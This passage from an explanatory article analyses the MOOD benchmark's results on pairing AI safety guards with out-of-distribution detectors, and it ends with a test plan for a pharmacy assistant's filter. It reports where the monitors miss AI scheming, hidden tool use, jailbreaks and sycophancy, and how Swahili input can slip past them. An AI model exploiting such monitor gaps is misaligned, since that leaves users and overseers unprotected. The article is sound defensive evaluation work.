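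The pharmacy could instead give each filter its own threshold and flag a message if either score is too high. If the guard and the detector each flag 0.5% of acceptable messages, together they flag at most 1%. A weighted sum can catch messages that score slightly high on both filters, but separate thresholds show which filter raised the flag, so the pharmacy could refuse messages the guard flags and send staff those that are merely unfamiliar.

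### What the combination caught

The table gives recall for guards based on Gemma 2 9B, at a false positive rate of 1% on familiar safe conversations. The perplexity score comes from a separate copy of the model, fine-tuned on safe conversations. The distance uses the guard's own activations at the last token.

| Conversations | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
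|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known unsafe | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
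| Published average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven withheld sets | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Recalculating the published averages shows that they include the known unsafe conversations. Without them, the guard's average recall on withheld failures is 31.3% instead of 38.8%, and the gain from adding both detectors is about eight points instead of seven.

Most of the gain comes from jailbreaks and scheming. Every combination in the table has recall below 9% on tool deception and insecure code. Adding perplexity even lowers recall on both kinds of tool deception. Feng and colleagues attribute this to averaging across tokens, which hides the few strange ones in such a conversation.

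Mahalanobis distance does poorly for a different reason. In a plot of a larger guard's activations, familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, from safe to unsafe. Conversations of several withheld kinds lay near the same line despite their new content. The guard may have discarded the differences, much as Li and colleagues' image classifier grouped dogs with cats. Insecure code and tool deception lay further from the line and had the largest relative gains, but even a small improvement looks large in relative terms when recall starts at or near zero.

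The size of the gain depends on the choice of activations. Feng and colleagues computed the distance in six ways, taking activations from either the original model or the guard and combining tokens in one of three ways. The version in the table raised the published average by 6.0 points, and the other five raised it by 0.5 to 1.8. If they chose that version because of these results, the withheld sets were not completely unseen.

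The gain from adding Mahalanobis distance also depends on the threshold. In a separate comparison, it raised the average by only 1.2 points at a false positive rate of 0.5%, but by 12.2 points at 2%. The averages at 1% in that comparison are slightly lower than in the main results. A service where unwanted inputs are rare may need a false positive rate far below 0.5%, and MOOD has no results for rates that low.

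Asking a model directly for a judgement worked badly. Feng and colleagues trained models to follow general instructions, gave them written principles and asked them to rate how well each conversation complied. At a 1% false positive rate, the ratings had an average recall of 18.2% with Gemma 2 9B and zero with the other five base models. They attribute the Gemma result to the low ratings it sometimes gave safe conversations. If more than 1% of safe conversations get the lowest rating, no threshold can flag anything without exceeding that false positive rate. An ensemble of five guards didn't help either, because the guards mostly made the same mistakes.

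### Comparison with a larger guard

Feng and colleagues report that adding OOD detection can help more than using a guard 20 times larger. This is true of the Qwen2.5 models, where the 1.5-billion-parameter guard with both detectors had a published average of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for the 32-billion-parameter guard alone. On known unsafe conversations, however, the larger guard scored higher, with 88.6% against 84.2%.

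The result does not hold for Gemma 2. The 2-billion-parameter guard with both detectors averaged 34.8%, while the 27-billion-parameter guard alone averaged 40.4%. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings did not suit the larger model, and better training would presumably widen the gap. OOD detection adds little computation to a small guard, but these results don't establish that the combination can generally replace a larger guard.

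### Would more varied training data solve the problem?

Commercial guards train on many more kinds of harm than MOOD's guards do. To test whether this variety helps with new kinds, Feng and colleagues added some of the withheld sets to the training data and tested on the others.

They trained a separate guard for each of the six added sets, counting a failure as caught if any guard flagged it, and compared this with a single guard trained on all six. If the single guard does better, the variety of the training sets has helped beyond the similarity between any two sets. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B, without OOD detectors.

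| Failure tested | Original guard | Any of six guards | Single guard trained on six sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

Varied data clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool use, but elsewhere it made little difference or made results worse. Feng and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on varied data alone, which seems right given the result for insecure code. But the comparison probably understates the benefit of varied data, because six guards with a 1% false positive rate each can together flag up to 6% of safe conversations, while the single guard is held to 1%.

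The single guard also averages 51.8% over the seven sets, compared with 39.2% for the original guard with both OOD detectors. Some of this gain comes from the similarity between the two tool-deception sets, and the effect varies by model. With Qwen2.5 32B, a guard trained on the other six sets caught only 0.5% of hidden tool use. Still, an operator who can collect examples of more kinds of violation should do that and also add an OOD detector.

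Other tests that withhold categories also gave uneven results. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports that a small guard did about as well on three of four risk topics withheld from training as it did with full training. On the fourth, copyright violations, its accuracy fell to 62.2%. Those topics were all harmful requests from one dataset, so they differed less from the training data than MOOD's failures do. *ProGuard* (2025) removes half the categories from a list of harms and tests whether guards can tell if an unsafe example fits one of the remaining categories. Most guards had trouble recognising the examples that no longer fitted. A guard may therefore block a new harm but label it as a known one, so staff reading the logs would not notice that it is new.

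### The cost to harmless but unfamiliar messages

MOOD includes 500 harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the share flagged to 10.9%, adding Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%, and adding both raised it to 97.8%. Yet the filter with Mahalanobis distance flagged only 1.8% of the insecure code. For a pharmacy with Swahili-speaking customers, perplexity looks like the better choice because it provides much of the gain on withheld failures with far fewer false alarms.

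Feng and colleagues then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the distance. The share of Swahili conversations that were flagged fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, while the published average recall stayed at 44.8%.

So few examples can have such a large effect because Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in each direction. Suppose the English examples have a variance of 1 in some direction and Swahili examples lie 200 units away. If a share p of the sample is Swahili, the variance rises to roughly 1 + 200²p, and the distance in that direction falls from 200 to about

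200 / √(1 + 200²p)

With 20 Swahili conversations in a sample of 40,000, p is 0.0005 and the distance is about 44.

This correction affects every message that differs from the sample mainly by being in Swahili, including a forger's request. Before the addition, the detector would probably have flagged a Swahili forgery because of its language. Afterwards, stopping it depends mostly on the guard. Suppose the guard catches 60% of Swahili forgeries and the detector independently flags 7.6% of all Swahili messages. Together they catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.924, or about 63%, of Swahili forgeries, compared with over 99% when the detector flagged 98.4% of Swahili messages.

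MOOD cannot measure this loss because it has no unsafe Swahili conversations. The unchanged recall comes from the same unsafe test sets as before. The guard's false positive rate of zero on Swahili is not very reassuring either, since a guard that could not read Swahili and passed everything would also have a rate of zero.

Tests in African languages suggest the loss could be large. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) gave guards written policies and conversations in which an assistant followed or broke those policies. The table gives F1 scores. The African-language figures cover ten languages, including Swahili.

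| Guard | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | Both in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 97.3% | 84.9% | 78.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 95.1% | 81.5% | 52.0% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 82.1% | 67.8% | 75.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2% | 44.5% | 37.6% |

Keeping the policy in English was better for both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard but worse for DynaGuard.

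The kind of error a guard makes matters as well as its score. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on safe and unsafe requests written around the same local situations, in ten African languages. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful requests, while the other guards tended to flag harmless ones. If the pharmacy's guard tends to miss harmful requests in Swahili, making Swahili familiar to the OOD detector removes protection against the requests the guard misses.

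Other additions can cause the same problem. A care home ordering for 40 residents may write long lists of names and medicines, and adding its messages makes bulk orders look familiar, including fraudulent ones. The pharmacy can limit the effect by giving each new kind of message its own centre instead of widening one covariance matrix to cover every kind. A Swahili tax question might then still be far from the Swahili dosage questions. MOOD did not test this remedy.

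### When the operator has no reference data

MOOD shows that an OOD detector can help a guard when both are trained on the same known data. An unfamiliar conversation is then one for which the guard had no similar training examples, which is a good reason to distrust its verdict. The pharmacy doesn't know what data the assistant or an off-the-shelf guard was trained on. It can fit a detector to its own old messages, even using the activations of an open-weight guard, but the distance then measures how much a new message differs from those old messages, not from the guard's training data.

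Suppose the guard has trained on thousands of requests in Spanish, but the pharmacy has had no Spanish customers yet. The detector flags the first Spanish message, although the guard can classify it accurately. The detector can also pass Swahili messages that the guard classifies poorly, if the pharmacy's old messages include enough Swahili. The pharmacy's results will therefore probably differ from MOOD's and may be worse, especially because one-class detectors fitted to a narrow sample tend to reject anything new.

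The results could also be better for some kinds of message. The pharmacy's traffic is much narrower than the general conversations in MOOD, so homework questions and tax returns should stand out more. The only way to find out is to test the filter on the pharmacy's own messages.

### A test plan for the pharmacy

The test needs harmful and harmless messages in both familiar and unfamiliar forms. A filter could do well by ignoring unfamiliarity if all the unfamiliar messages were harmless, or by flagging everything unfamiliar if they were all harmful.

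| Purpose of the message | Familiar form | Unfamiliar form |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Dosage question in English | Dosage question in Swahili, or about a newly approved medicine |
| Unwanted, in a category used to build the filter | Request to change the number of tablets | The same request in Swahili |
| Unwanted, in a withheld category | Request to collect another patient's medicine by deception | The same request in Swahili |

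1. **Withhold whole categories.** Divide the unwanted messages by what the sender is trying to achieve. Choose one category and keep it out of everything used to build the filter, including the examples in the policy, the training data, λ and the threshold. Holding back a random tenth of all forgeries would only test new wordings of a known request. Repeat the test with each category withheld in turn, and keep one category sealed for the final version.

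2. **Write new messages.** The pharmacy cannot remove anything from an off-the-shelf guard's training, but the guard is less likely to have seen messages that staff wrote privately. If the guard follows a written policy, leave out the rule for the withheld category. In a rule-deletion test, the guard should then pass the message. Here the pharmacy wants to know whether any other part of the filter would stop it.

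3. **Include unfamiliar harmless messages.** Besides Swahili, these could include dictated messages without punctuation, text pasted from a foreign leaflet, and questions from people in other trades, such as a vet. Write a harmful counterpart for each form.

4. **Set λ and the threshold, then freeze them.** Use one set of familiar acceptable messages and known violations to choose them, and another to measure the results. Compare the guard alone, the detector alone and the combination on the same messages. If the combination catches nothing extra in the withheld categories, it isn't worth its false alarms.

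5. **Report each category separately.** Recall of 95% on altered prescriptions, 90% on off-task requests and 4% on impersonation averages 63%, which describes none of them. With 100 messages in a category and a recall near 50%, the margin of error is about ten points either way. Languages need separate figures for each kind of harm too. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) describes a careful Swahili evaluation of fraud and data leaks by AI agents, and points out that it leaves the detection of harmful content and jailbreaks untested.

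6. **Read the flags and some of the passes.** A pharmacist should label them without seeing the filter's verdict. Where the filter confidently disagrees with a test label, check the label as well. Guo and colleagues found faulty labels in three public benchmarks this way. Staff should also read the assistant's replies. Azime and colleagues found that models often failed to help with harmful requests in African languages only because their replies were garbled or incomplete, and such a failure should not count as a refusal.

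7. **Test every addition to the reference.** Before adding 20 harmless Swahili messages, run the Swahili forgeries through the filter, and run them again afterwards. If recall falls from 95% to 60%, the pharmacy could keep sending Swahili messages to a pharmacist until it has a guard that handles the language better.

8. **Check what happens when a filter gives no verdict.** Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found that guards that reason before answering can run out of tokens and return an empty response, which the software then records as a default score. If that score means "safe", the filter has stopped working without anyone noticing.

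9. **Repeat the test after each change of model or policy.** This includes changes to the assistant, because a new version may comply with requests that the old one refused. A new guard needs a new λ and threshold even if its scores look similar. Once the pharmacy has used a withheld category to improve the filter, that category is no longer unforeseen, and the next round needs a new one.

Between tests, the pharmacy can watch for changes in the scores. Leong compared a moving window of 100 scores with earlier ones, using the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. This detected 86.8% of artificial changes in traffic, after about 40 steps on average. Most of those changes replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, a more drastic change than a pharmacy would normally see. An alarm shows that the scores have changed but not whether the filter has become less accurate, so staff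 would still need to read and label some recent messages.
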